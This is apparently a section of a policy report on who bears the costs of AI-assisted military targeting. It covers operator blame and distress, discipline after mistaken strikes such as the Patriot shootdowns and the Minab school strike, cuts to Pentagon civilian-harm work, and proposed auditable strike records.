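Supplying a war can also put a company's buildings at risk. In the first days of the Iran war, Amazon's cloud division reported that drones had directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. It described structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, and urged customers to move their data elsewhere.

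Amazon has to repair the buildings and replace equipment, and it loses fees while the service is down, along with any credits it gives to customers. The customers lose sales and working time. They may recover very little of this, because cloud contracts commonly excuse the provider for interruptions caused by war and ordinary property insurance usually excludes war damage. A shop in Dubai whose payment system failed may therefore bear a cost of the campaign even though it has no connection to any army.

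The account should list the repair cost as "unknown" unless Amazon or an insurer has given a figure. Investigators should be wary of estimates based on the price of a new data centre, because a damaged building may need only part of its equipment replaced.

These attacks belong in an account of the whole war, because no public evidence connects the drones to the school. To count Amazon's loss as a cost of military AI in particular, an investigator would also need evidence that Iran chose the buildings because of the company's military work. Iran may have picked them because they were large, valuable American property within range of its drones.

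## Tracing what falls on operators and commanders

People who run a targeting system or approve its proposals can be harmed in two main ways after a mistaken strike. They may be blamed and face a reprimand, the loss of their command or prosecution. They may also suffer psychologically from having helped kill people who should not have been killed. Either can happen without the other, so investigators have to look for them separately.

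### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, people blame the nearest human operator, who had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas the operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Workers had left other valves shut after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. Operators also could not directly read the water level in the steam generator, so they inferred it from the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps.

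The operators made the accident worse. But a front-page headline two weeks later blamed it mainly on human error, and a presidential commission wrote that it would have been a minor incident without human failures. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that set it off, but they got much less attention.

An investigator can test for a crumple zone by comparing each person's control with the blame they received. A reviewer who had 20 seconds and a misleading screen, and then lost their career, was in a crumple zone, but a commander who saw a warning and dismissed it was not, even if the punishment was harsh.

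### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system, whose errors killed three allied airmen during the invasion of Iraq, is a good test because several inquiries described what the crews saw. On 22 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's radar display showed the jet as a radar-seeking missile heading straight for the crew. The system sent an electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, and got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

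The Cove gives a longer time, three minutes from the misclassification to the Tornado's destruction. The two figures are compatible because the longer one includes the Patriot missile's flight.

The crew controlled very little of this. The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered models from all over the world and not just those Iraq had. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture, and the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the cockpit probably didn't display. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the plane as its path changed, but the Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system.

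US Central Command found no negligence, and American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that nobody faced charges or discipline. The operators therefore did not become a moral crumple zone, at least formally. Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder, which was one of the causes the British board found and the one located on the victims' aircraft.

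The second shootdown came 11 days later and killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes it from the point of view of an Army psychologist who had worked on the system for decades. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that people could take a second look before anything fired. Then interference between radars produced a false missile track. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

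Central Command's summary gives the director's post a more deliberate role than Hawley's account, in which the director misunderstood a setting. According to the summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile and became more confident because their reports agreed. The centre then ordered two missiles launched. The difference matters for blame because, in this version, the centre decided to shoot.

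The sources also seem to disagree about what happened to the director. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended that the director receive a general officer's reprimand for failing to stop the engagement after launch. Central Command's spokeswoman said that no disciplinary action was warranted. Senior officers may have rejected the recommendation, or they may have issued a reprimand and classed it as administrative, since the US military doesn't treat every reprimand as discipline. An investigator who asked only about "disciplinary action" could miss such a reprimand.

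The recommended reprimand fits Elish's idea well. Hawley thought it unwarranted because the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the young crews responsible. Hawley had warned about relying on the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. The officials who adopted that mode and cut crews' training had far more control than the director, yet no published account mentions a reprimand for any of them.

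The Patriot evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Elish's. Blame did move towards the nearest person in one case, but the military mostly avoided blaming anyone. The Patriot also fired defensively, under a threat that seemed seconds away. Staff who approve a building from a target list usually have more time, so they may deserve more of the blame if they don't use that time.

### What the work does to people

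Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow exposure to death or serious injury, and its symptoms include flashbacks and constant alertness. Moral injury is the lasting guilt, shame or anger of people who did, witnessed or failed to stop something they believe was wrong. It isn't a formal diagnosis, so it rarely appears in medical records.

Most of the figures on remote warfare come from the US Air Force. *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) reports that 4.3% of 1,084 operators had symptoms that fitted a PTSD diagnosis on a standard checklist, compared with 10% to 18% of troops returning from deployment. A second survey from the same year, *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in United States Air Force "Drone" Operators*, covered 1,094 crew members. Only 1.6%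 reported high levels of PTSD symptoms, though 10.7% reported high general distress. The samples were so similar that the scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between 4.3% and 1.6%. Anyone quoting a rate should therefore say how the researchers scored the answers.

Intelligence analysts are closer to the staff who work with Maven. *Reassessment of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder in United States Air Force Distributed Common Ground System Operators* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 1,091 people who analyse video and other intelligence from drones and aircraft. Of these, 14.4% had high distress, about twice the rate among support staff in the same organisation. Between 2.0% and 2.5% reported high PTSD symptoms, with no significant difference between the two groups.

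Not all of this distress comes from killing. Drone crews and analysts both named understaffing and shift work among their worst problems. Fewer than half of the people invited to the crew survey or the analyst survey responded, and those in the worst condition may have been either more eager or more afraid to take part.

Medical records are useful but incomplete. *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in the United States Air Force* (Otto and Webber, 2013) compared 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. In the records, 8.2% of the drone pilots and 6.0% of the others had a mental health problem, but the difference was no longer significant after adjustment for age, past problems and similar factors. Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues noted that records put PTSD among drone operators below 1%. In their sample that would be fewer than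 11 people, while the checklist flagged about 47. A doctor would not have diagnosed some of the 47, but others probably kept quiet because they could lose their flying duties or security clearance if diagnosed.

There is less evidence on moral injury. In *Moral Injury in U.S. Combat Veterans*, Wisco, Marx and colleagues (2017) surveyed 564 combat veterans from a national sample and found that 10.8% were troubled by their own violations of their moral values and 25.5% by other people's violations. No survey of similar size appears to have published such rates specifically for drone crews or targeting analysts.

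No published study appears to have screened people who approve targets that software proposes. The figures for drone crews may not apply to them, and it is hard to say whether they would be too high or too low. A drone crew may watch a man with his children for days, then kill him and count the bodies. Someone who approves an entry in Maven may see only a symbol on a map, which is probably easier to live with. But that person may approve dozens of targets in a shift and weeks later learn from the news that one was a school.

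Software may also change how responsible people feel. Crootof warns of "moral offloading", in which operators calm their doubts by leaving hard ethical decisions to a machine. If so, a low rate of distress after AI-assisted strikes could be a bad sign, because people who feel less responsible may also check less. But an analyst who trusted a recommendation and later found that it rested on a ten-year-old label might feel betrayed as well as guilty. Researchers could test both ideas by asking staff how responsible they felt for each approval, and again after they learned what the strike had hit.

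### Discipline after mistaken strikes

The severity of discipline has not followed the number of dead:

| Incident | People killed | What followed for those involved |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | 290 | No discipline |
| US bombing of Canadian troops, Afghanistan, 2002 | 4 | Pilot reprimanded and fined $5,672 |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | 2 | No discipline |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | 1 | Reprimand recommended; no discipline announced |
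| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | At least 42 | 16 people disciplined |
| Kabul drone strike, 2021 | 10 | No discipline |
| USS Gettysburg and a US jet, 2024 | 0 | Captain relieved; other measures undisclosed |
| Minab school, 2026 | At least 157 | None announced |

The pilot who bombed the Canadians had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. Pentagon leaders called the mistakes of the crew that shot down the airliner understandable and found no negligence, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported. In those cases the military punished a person who broke the rules and spared people who made mistakes while following them. Eight incidents are too few to establish a pattern, and after Kunduz the military did discipline people who had made a chain of errors, according to issuechronicle's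 *The Pentagon’s Mock ‘Investigation’ Into the Iran School Bombing*. The discipline was administrative, and nobody faced criminal charges.

If the pattern does hold, it gives targeting staff a career incentive to approve what the software recommends, even though approving without checking is riskier for the people at the target. An officer who approves a recommendation has usually followed the procedure, even if the target is wrong, but one who holds up 50 targets to check them has to explain the delay.

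On 29 August 2021, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The US was looking for a car bomb after an attack at the airport had killed 13 of its troops. Analysts had followed the car for about eight hours before the strike. Crootof attributes the mistake to confirmation bias, the habit of reading unclear evidence as support for what one already believes. A Pentagon investigation called the strike an "honest mistake", and in December Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody.

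Talbert and Wolfendale, in *Drone Warfare, Civilian Deaths, and the Narrative of Honest Mistakes*, object to that label. They argue that many people contribute to a strike and each knows only part of the picture, so an inquiry into what each person knew will tend to clear them all. They also argue that people can deserve blame for a harm they didn't intend if they missed the danger because they cared too little about it. This is persuasive as a criticism of the institution, but it does not show which individual in the Kabul chain was careless. Punishing somebody junior to satisfy the public would create the crumple zone Elish describes.

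The Pentagon has announced no discipline over the Minab strike and still withholds the inquiry's findings. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026) relays a claim by officials involved in the inquiry that the US knew within hours that it was responsible. Just Security describes the strike as the deadliest single US attack for civilians since 1991 and calls for holding individuals responsible where warranted.

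The reported cause, "overreliance on AI", could shift blame to lower ranks because it describes what users did. The people who relied on Maven did not cut the civilian-harm team or set the pace of the campaign. If the Pentagon eventually punishes only junior staff for trusting the software, the account should list those two decisions beside the punishments, with the rank of whoever made each one.

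### The dispute over an accountability gap

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of an accountability gap, in which a machine commits what looks like a war crime but no person had the intent or knowledge needed for a conviction. Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor, replied in a 2023 article, *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, that human soldiers already leave such a gap. A soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank commits no crime, even if a family is inside. Heller argues that the gap left by machines should worry us only if it is larger than the one human soldiers leave. He expects it to be smaller, because he expects machines to misidentify fewer targets.

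Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, replied in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She accepts that there is an accountability gap but denies that it is inevitable. She also thinks the comparison between humans and autonomous weapon systems (AWS) fails, because there are no good statistics on human targeting errors and because human and machine errors are increasingly hard to separate. People choose and label the data that trains the software, and the software then shapes what people decide. Since errors arise from this whole arrangement, she wants the law to look for responsibility across all of it.

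An invented example shows why both can have a point. Suppose that human crews wrongly kill 100 civilians and courts punish someone for 10 of the deaths. With new software, crews wrongly kill 60 and nobody is punished. Deaths without accountability have fallen from 90 to 60, as Heller would hope, but their share of wrongful deaths has risen from 90% to 100%, so an account should give both figures. Holland Michel (2024) likewise notes in *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies* that a technology can reduce both unintended harm and the chance that anyone answers for what remains.

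For decision-support systems, Bo has the better argument. At Minab, people created the false label, software reportedly recommended the site, and people approved it, so asking whether "the human" or "the machine" made the mistake is unhelpful. Her approach is harder to apply in court because prosecutors have to charge a person. Bo expects the law to rely less on intent and more on whether someone knew of a risk or failed to supervise. That could make senior commanders liable for bypassing warnings, but it could also make a reviewer liable for "failing to supervise" a system that gave them 20 seconds. Bo warns against wrongly placing responsibility on operators.

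Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, propose to close the gap by adapting existing doctrines. Commanders can already be liable under international law when they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Scharf and Bazzy would treat an AI system as a "digital subordinate" and extend the role of commander to developers, procurement officers and operators. They would also treat the system as a "digital co-perpetrator", so that a person who knowingly relied on it in a way that made unlawful outcomes more likely could be liable as an accessory. They prefer this approach to strict liability, which would not require proof of fault.

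The accessory approach is the more promising of their ideas, because it depends on what a person knew. The subordinate comparison is strained, because a commander can order a soldier to stop and punish one who disobeys, but software has no intent and nobody can punish it. Calling an operator its "commander" would also suggest that the person with the least control has the most. Bo, writing in 2025, knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system, so no court has tested these ideas.

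Crootof mainly blames the way the Pentagon decides what to attack. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan. The Pentagon responded with a plan in 2022 and hired about 166 people to reduce such mistakes, but under Pete Hegseth it scrapped the policies and cut the posts. Crootof thinks nobody should be criminally liable for a wartime act unless they acted wilfully. She would rather compensate victims and give the institution a reason to improve.

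Her diagnosis fits the Minab evidence well, since the bad data, the ignored warnings and the missing staff were all failures of process. But blaming the process can mean blaming nobody, even though particular officials design it and decide to cut it. If CNN's sources are right that commanders knowingly bypassed warnings for speed, those commanders' decisions deserve to be examined individually, whatever the faults of the system.

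### Entering the costs

| Entry | What to record | A common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Screening results | Share above the threshold, before and after the strike, beside comparable staff | Treating a positive screen as a diagnosis |
| Medical discharges | Number, condition, and pay lost | Counting only people who left at once |
| Disability claims | Claims filed, refused and granted; amounts paid | Counting the payment twice |
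| Discipline | Each action by rank, with the person's authority over the decision | Writing "none" when the outcome is secret |

Only distress above the rate among similar staff elsewhere counts as harm from the work. If 14% of 200 targeting staff report high distress, compared with 7% of similar staff, the excess is 14 people. This comparison links the 14 cases only to the job in general. To link any of them to one strike, an investigator would have to compare the people who worked on it with colleagues who didn't, using screening from before and after the strike. The military would need to have screened both groups beforehand and to repeat the screening for years, since some people seek help only after they leave.

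A disability payment moves part of the loss from the operator to taxpayers, as an ex gratia payment does for a victim's family. The disability payment can be much larger, mainly because payments to victims are so small. At a hypothetical $1,800 a month for 40 years, one veteran would receive $864,000, more than the $785,000 it would cost to pay $5,000 for each of the 157 people killed at Minab.

The official penalty may be the smallest part of what a disciplined officer loses. The pilot fined $5,672 also received a reprimand, which can end an officer's chances of promotion. If it blocks a promotion worth $1,500 a month for ten years, the officer loses $180,000, more than 30 times the fine. An investigator should follow the careers of everyone in the chain for several years, including those the inquiry cleared. Sorting the results by rank shows whether penalties fell on the people who had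 the authority to stop the strike.

Operators can bear a cost even when they are not disciplined. The crew that shot down the Tornado faced no charges, but they know they killed two allies. People may resign, pay for a lawyer during an inquiry that clears them, or live with guilt that no form records. Others may put the strike behind them easily, so without screening results, the entry for psychological harm should be "unknown".

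That is the right entry for Minab, where no public information shows how the staff have fared. The entry for discipline should read "withheld" and give the date of the latest request for the inquiry's findings. If the military does release health data, it should combine small groups. Only one person was left on Central Command's civilian-harm team, so a screening result for the team would reveal that person's medical information.

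## Keeping records that outsiders can check

Anyone writing an account of Minab has to mark many details "withheld" or "unknown", partly because different organisations record the harm and the decision. Airwars can name the children who died but can't see what was on the officers' screens. The Pentagon can find that out, but its reports on civilian deaths don't have to mention software. A useful record would cover both the harm and the decision, and somebody outside the chain of command would be able to check it.

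### The Pentagon's yearly count

A 2017 law, since amended, requires the Pentagon to report to Congress by 1 May each year on civilian casualties from the previous year's operations. The report must list each operation that the Pentagon confirms or reasonably suspects harmed civilians, with the date, place and numbers killed and injured. The Pentagon must also publish an unclassified version, unless the defence secretary certifies that publication would threaten national security. The law doesn't require the report to say whether software proposed the target or how long anyone reviewed it.

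The findings for 2025 reached reporters before the Pentagon published them. The Associated Press' *U.S. airstrikes killed over 150 civilians in Yemen* (2026), which appeared in August, more than three months after the deadline, describes three strikes in April 2025 that killed 153 civilians and injured 243. One, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 and injured 171. According to the article, the assessment had gone to Congress, yet a Pentagon official said the department would submit the report "in the coming months". Accounts of the strikes should therefore cite these figures as leaked until they can cite an official copy.

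Airwars counted at least 224 civilian deaths in the same Yemen campaign, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Pentagon acknowledged about two-thirds of that number. For 2020, it acknowledged less than a quarter of Airwars' worldwide minimum. The share may be higher for Yemen largely because the deaths there were much harder to miss than a strike that kills two people in a village. More than half of the acknowledged deaths happened at one port, and Houthi television broadcast pictures of the bodies.

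CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026) treats 153 as the total for all American operations in 2025. If that is right, the Pentagon acknowledged no civilian deaths from its record 124 strikes in Somalia that year. The total also leaves out people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, because the administration regards them as enemy fighters. Readers can't check that judgment from the total alone.

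The Minab school attack belongs in the next report, due on 1 May 2027. Inclusion requires only reasonable suspicion, and Admiral Cooper has already told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, so the Pentagon would find it very hard to justify leaving it out.

### The programme of 2022

The Pentagon had been building a better system under its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published in August 2022. The plan set out 133 actions under 11 objectives, all due by the end of September 2025. The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated the plan in a May 2026 report, DoD OIG (2026).

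The plan put specialists in the regional commands to study where civilians were and to assess harm after strikes. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained staff and collected lessons. Red teams, whose job is to argue the opposing case, would challenge how targets were identified. A shared database would hold every command's reports of harm in one format.

The database mattered most for outside checking, because nobody can compare commands that record harm in different ways. Its developers had finished three of five planned stages and expected to launch it on 1 October 2025. The Army then stopped funding it. DoD OIG found that the centre needed the database for three of its nine legal duties.

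The programme was behind schedule before anyone cut it. Fourteen parts of the Pentagon told inspectors that they had trouble hiring qualified people. The steering committee took more than two years to name the office responsible for each action, and even then some entries listed only "combatant commands". Each office reported its own progress, and an official called the data incomplete and inaccurate. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four.

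Early that year Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping a small office in Washington and closing the programme. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that nine commanders chose the smallest cut and two asked to keep everything. CENTCOM warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". Ismay and Khan's *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* reports that staff learned in March that their offices would close.

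The workforce fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time, and the centre's staff fell from 40 to nine. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Luján (2026), 11 senators say the cuts also removed specialists from the teams that develop targets and closed the whole civilian-harm office at the command for special operations raids.

Sources disagree about how many people CENTCOM started with. Cooper has confirmed a cut from ten people to one, while ProPublica cites memos that put the full staff at 16 and the minimum needed at nine. The larger number may include posts that were vacant or already gone when Cooper's count began. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) adds that CENTCOM refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Anyone recording the cut should give it as "from 10–16 to one, with a few posts reportedly refilled"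 and find out whether the new staff arrived before 28 February.

### The Pentagon's reasons, and what the cuts saved

Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the work "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". The acting head of the Army argued that the programme duplicated other work and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it. Officers already have a legal duty to verify targets, and military lawyers review them. But at Minab none of those checks removed a school from the target list, so it is hard to argue that another check would have been redundant.

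Congress has not repealed the law, which still requires the Pentagon to run the centre and to maintain a policy with uniform standards for recording civilian harm. The under secretary for policy told inspectors that the Pentagon was complying because the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a compliance plan and said policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. DoD OIG rejected his argument because the law lists tasks the centre has to perform. The inspectors' reading is better, since a centre with nine employees and no database can't do everything the law assigns to it.

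All civilian-protection work across the commands cost about $80 million a year, including $7 million for the centre. If spending fell in line with staff, the cuts saved about $70 million a year, the price of roughly 35 Tomahawks. The number of deaths that the programme would have to prevent to justify that money depends on the value of a death:

| Value per death | Deaths prevented each year to cover $70 million |
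|---|---|
| $14.2 million (value of a statistical life) | About 5 |
| $300,000 (airliner settlement, wage earner) | About 230 |
| $5,000 (top of the usual ex gratia range) | 14,000 |

At the first rate, which suits spending decisions, five deaths are about 3% of the deaths the Pentagon acknowledged for 2025. The 157 deaths at Minab come to $2.23 billion, or about 32 years of savings.

Nobody knows whether the programme would have prevented the Minab strike. A full team might not have looked at that building, and commanders in a hurry might not have listened. One defence official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. But the comparison can be made without knowing this. If a full team had a one-in-ten chance of stopping the attack, it would have saved about 16 lives on average, worth about $223 million, or three years of savings. A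 fair test of the whole programme would use an average year, because any safety measure looks better when judged on the worst day of a war.

The cuts also limited what the Pentagon could find out. In May Cooper said that CENTCOM had one active civilian casualty investigation after using 13,629 munitions, and no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. When Airwars tried to report deaths from the January attack on Venezuela, it learned that the responsible command had no way to receive such reports. The law requires a public channel for allegations. Without one, the official count may be low only because victims had nowhere to send their evidence.

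The Pentagon may partly reverse course. In April Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, proposed reviving the programme with 70 full-time staff, and the commanders supported him. He wrote that this would cover investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. He did not list the staff who challenge a target beforehand, though the plan would let regional commands rebuild their teams.

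### Changes to targeting after Minab

CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Besides the checks for inconsistent intelligence, the software now helps analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source information, such as websites and public maps, and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

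These changes address the right weakness, because public sources clearly identified the Minab building as a school. But Maven still can't correct the military's official intelligence databases. If an analyst removes a target from today's list after a warning, the false label may stay in the database for the next planner. An analyst's 2019 note about the school was lost in much the same way. Somebody needs to track whether each warning leads to a correction in the database.

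The centre has also built an AI assistant for civilian assessments. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed to produce an assessment by 97%, which would turn ten hours into 18 minutes. That figure doesn't measure accuracy. The assistant could give a small staff time to examine more targets, or it could produce reassuring documents that nobody reads closely. An exercise with planted errors would show which happens, and the Pentagon should publish the share of errors caught alongside the time saved.

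### What damage registers add

Governments have built other records from claims by the people who suffered the loss. The Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in The Hague in 2023, collects claims for loss, injury and damage that Russia's invasion has caused in Ukraine since 24 February 2022. It began accepting claims in April 2024, starting with those for damaged or destroyed homes.

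The register has more than 40 categories of claim, divided between individuals, the Ukrainian state, and companies and other organisations. Individuals can claim for harms such as the death of a close relative, serious injury, displacement, lost property or lost access to public services. They file through Ukraine's government app, which confirms their identity, and attach evidence such as photographs and inspection reports. Staff check whether each claim is eligible, and a board decides whether to record it. The register doesn't rule on whether the claim is justified or how much it is worth.

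Those decisions will fall to an International Claims Commission. Thirty-four countries and the European Union signed the convention creating it in December 2025, when the register held more than 80,000 claims. The commission can start only after 25 ratifications and once it has enough money to begin work. (Who should supply the money for awards is a separate problem.)

Splitting the work this way lets people preserve evidence while it is fresh, without waiting for a war to end or for states to agree on payment. But the second stage may never come. In 2006 the United Nations created a register for damage from Israel's barrier in the West Bank. It has collected more than 70,000 claims, but no body exists to decide or pay them.

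A similar register for Iran could record the lasting injuries, lost schooling and medical bills that death counts omit. It shouldn't depend on the Iranian government alone, which at first overstated the Minab toll and has left families afraid to speak. An international staff could take claims directly and compare them with the names Airwars has collected, but even a perfect register would cover only the victims' losses.

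| System | What it records | Who checks it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's yearly report | Incidents that the Pentagon confirms or suspects | Congress, with little independent evidence | Software, review time, people it classes as fighters |
| Database of the 2022 programme | Reports of harm in a standard format | The protection centre, had it opened | It never came into use |
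| Airwars' archive | Named victims, places, sources | Anyone, from the saved sources | What officers saw and decided |
| Ukraine's register | Claimed losses, with evidence | Register staff and board | How the attacker chose the target |

### A minimum record for each strike

To connect a loss to a decision, the military would have to keep a record of each AI-assisted strike. That term should cover any strike where software proposed, ranked or helped verify the target. A narrower definition would make it easier for commands to claim that the software only displayed information. The military would also have to apply the definition before each strike, because after the al-Qaim strike the US military had "no way of knowing" whether AI had played a part.

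| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Systems | Each program involved, with its supplier and version |
| Date of the data | When someone last confirmed the target's use, beside the dates of the latest image and edit |
| Recommendation | A copy of what the approver saw, and whether a person had already chosen the target |
| Reviewers | Rank, role and a coded identity for everyone who could have stopped the strike |
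| Minutes | How long each reviewer had the file open, and what else they consulted |
| Objections | Every warning or doubt, who dismissed it and why |
| Outcome | Approved, postponed or rejected; what the weapon hit |
| Later harm | Deaths, injuries and damage, with sources, added as evidence arrives |

Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes the March letter in which House Democrats asked about Maven's role at Minab. An official with this record could have answered them in minutes.

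The military should keep the same fields, except later harm, for targets that reviewers rejected. Otherwise nobody can calculate how often people disagree with the software. When the objections field is empty, the military should also record whether nobody objected or nobody was asked.

Software can record versions, times and screens automatically, so most of the record takes almost no staff time. People would mainly have to write a reason when they dismissed a warning. If 100 of a day's 1,000 targets carried warnings and each reason took two minutes to write, the staff would spend a total of three hours and 20 minutes. A commander who doesn't have two minutes to explain why a target with an old entry is safe to bomb probably shouldn't approve the strike.

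The log could still be misleading. A reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else, so the minutes recorded show how long the reviewer had to read it more than how long they spent reading. Officers may also write objections just to protect themselves, or avoid writing any because they fear for their careers. Aviation partly addresses similar fears by giving American pilots some protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. Targeting staff could have similar protection when they record honest doubts, but it shouldn't cover a commander who knowingly ignores a warning.

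### Who could hold the record, and what could stay secret

Neither the command nor the supplier should hold the only copy of the records. The command needs a copy for its own work, but it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing entry. The supplier may already hold some of the technical data, and its interests differ from the command's. After a mistake, each has a reason to blame the other, so matching copies held by both would be harder to falsify.

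An outside auditor with security clearance could hold a third copy or have a right to inspect the first. The Pentagon's inspector general is the obvious candidate, but in the 2022 programme officials refused to let inspectors observe a steering committee meeting or use the tool that tracked progress. The president can also dismiss an inspector general. The Government Accountability Office answers to Congress and would be more independent of the Pentagon, though it would need a clear legal right to see strike records.

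The military has good reasons to keep parts of these records secret. They could reveal an informant, the limits of a sensor, or which disguises fool the software. A complete archive would also attract foreign hackers. But Iran already knows that a missile hit a school in Minab, and it knows when the building became a school. The need for secrecy can justify withholding particular fields, or delaying their release, but it doesn't justify failing to keep the record.

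Sealed logs would let outsiders check for tampering without reading anything secret. Each night, a program would run the day's records through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short code. Changing a single character in the file produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the code. Adding a long random number to each file stops anyone from testing guesses about its contents. The command would send only the code to the auditor. If a court opened the records ten years later, it could repeat the calculation and see whether the codes matched.

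A matching code proves that nobody changed the record after sealing it, but not that the record was true or complete. To find missing entries, the auditor could compare the log with the weapons inventory. CENTCOM knew it had used 13,629 munitions, so the auditor could ask for the entry behind each one. The auditor would start by investigating any munitions that match no entry.

Releasing records after a delay would serve the public and the victims. Within 60 days, the Pentagon could publish the date, place, known harm and whether software was involved. Within a year, it could publish the age of the data and the length of the review. More sensitive fields could wait ten years or longer. The early deadlines matter because a family that learns of a supplier's role only in year five may have run out of time to sue.

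### Proposals in Congress

Lawmakers attached most of the 2026 proposals to the annual defence bill. In June senators added a provision to withhold Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted its Minab investigation, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, reports that the provision also covered the boat strikes. It might force the Pentagon to hand over one investigation, but the next family affected by a strike would need another provision.

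In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version of the findings within a week and a plan to prevent a repeat. The Pentagon told Stewart and Ali that the investigation was "ongoing", although the general in charge had submitted findings in April.

Two other proposals dealt with AI directly. Senator Mark Kelly's amendment would ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). That wouldn't have changed much at Minab if a person approved the strike, as everyone involved seems to accept one did. The House committee's bill is more useful because it would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that influence target development and recommendations to attack, including decision-support systems like Maven. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian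 Protection in the Age of Military AI*, welcomed the steps in Congress but found important gaps in protection for civilians.

Neither AI proposal would automatically suspend a system after a disaster. Brian Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" in Foreign Policy In Focus, under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would automatically suspend the system in comparable missions and trigger an independent review and a public explanation. He borrows the idea of an error budget from software engineering, where a team stops releasing new features once failures pass an agreed level. The Red Cross has similarly recommended retesting or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or legality.

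A full suspension could also do harm. Staff who lose Maven in the middle of a war may fall back on spreadsheets and the same outdated database, and an enemy could fabricate a massacre to trigger the rule. A narrower rule would work better. After Minab, CENTCOM could have kept the platform running but barred strikes on any fixed target whose use nobody had confirmed recently. The rule would also need a threshold, and a force can't apply an error budget without measuring its errors, so it would need the strike record first.

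None of these proposals was law in early December. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defence bill, and the House released a version the same day. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two still differed. A provision in a committee's June draft may not appear in the final act, so an account should cite only the text that the president signs.

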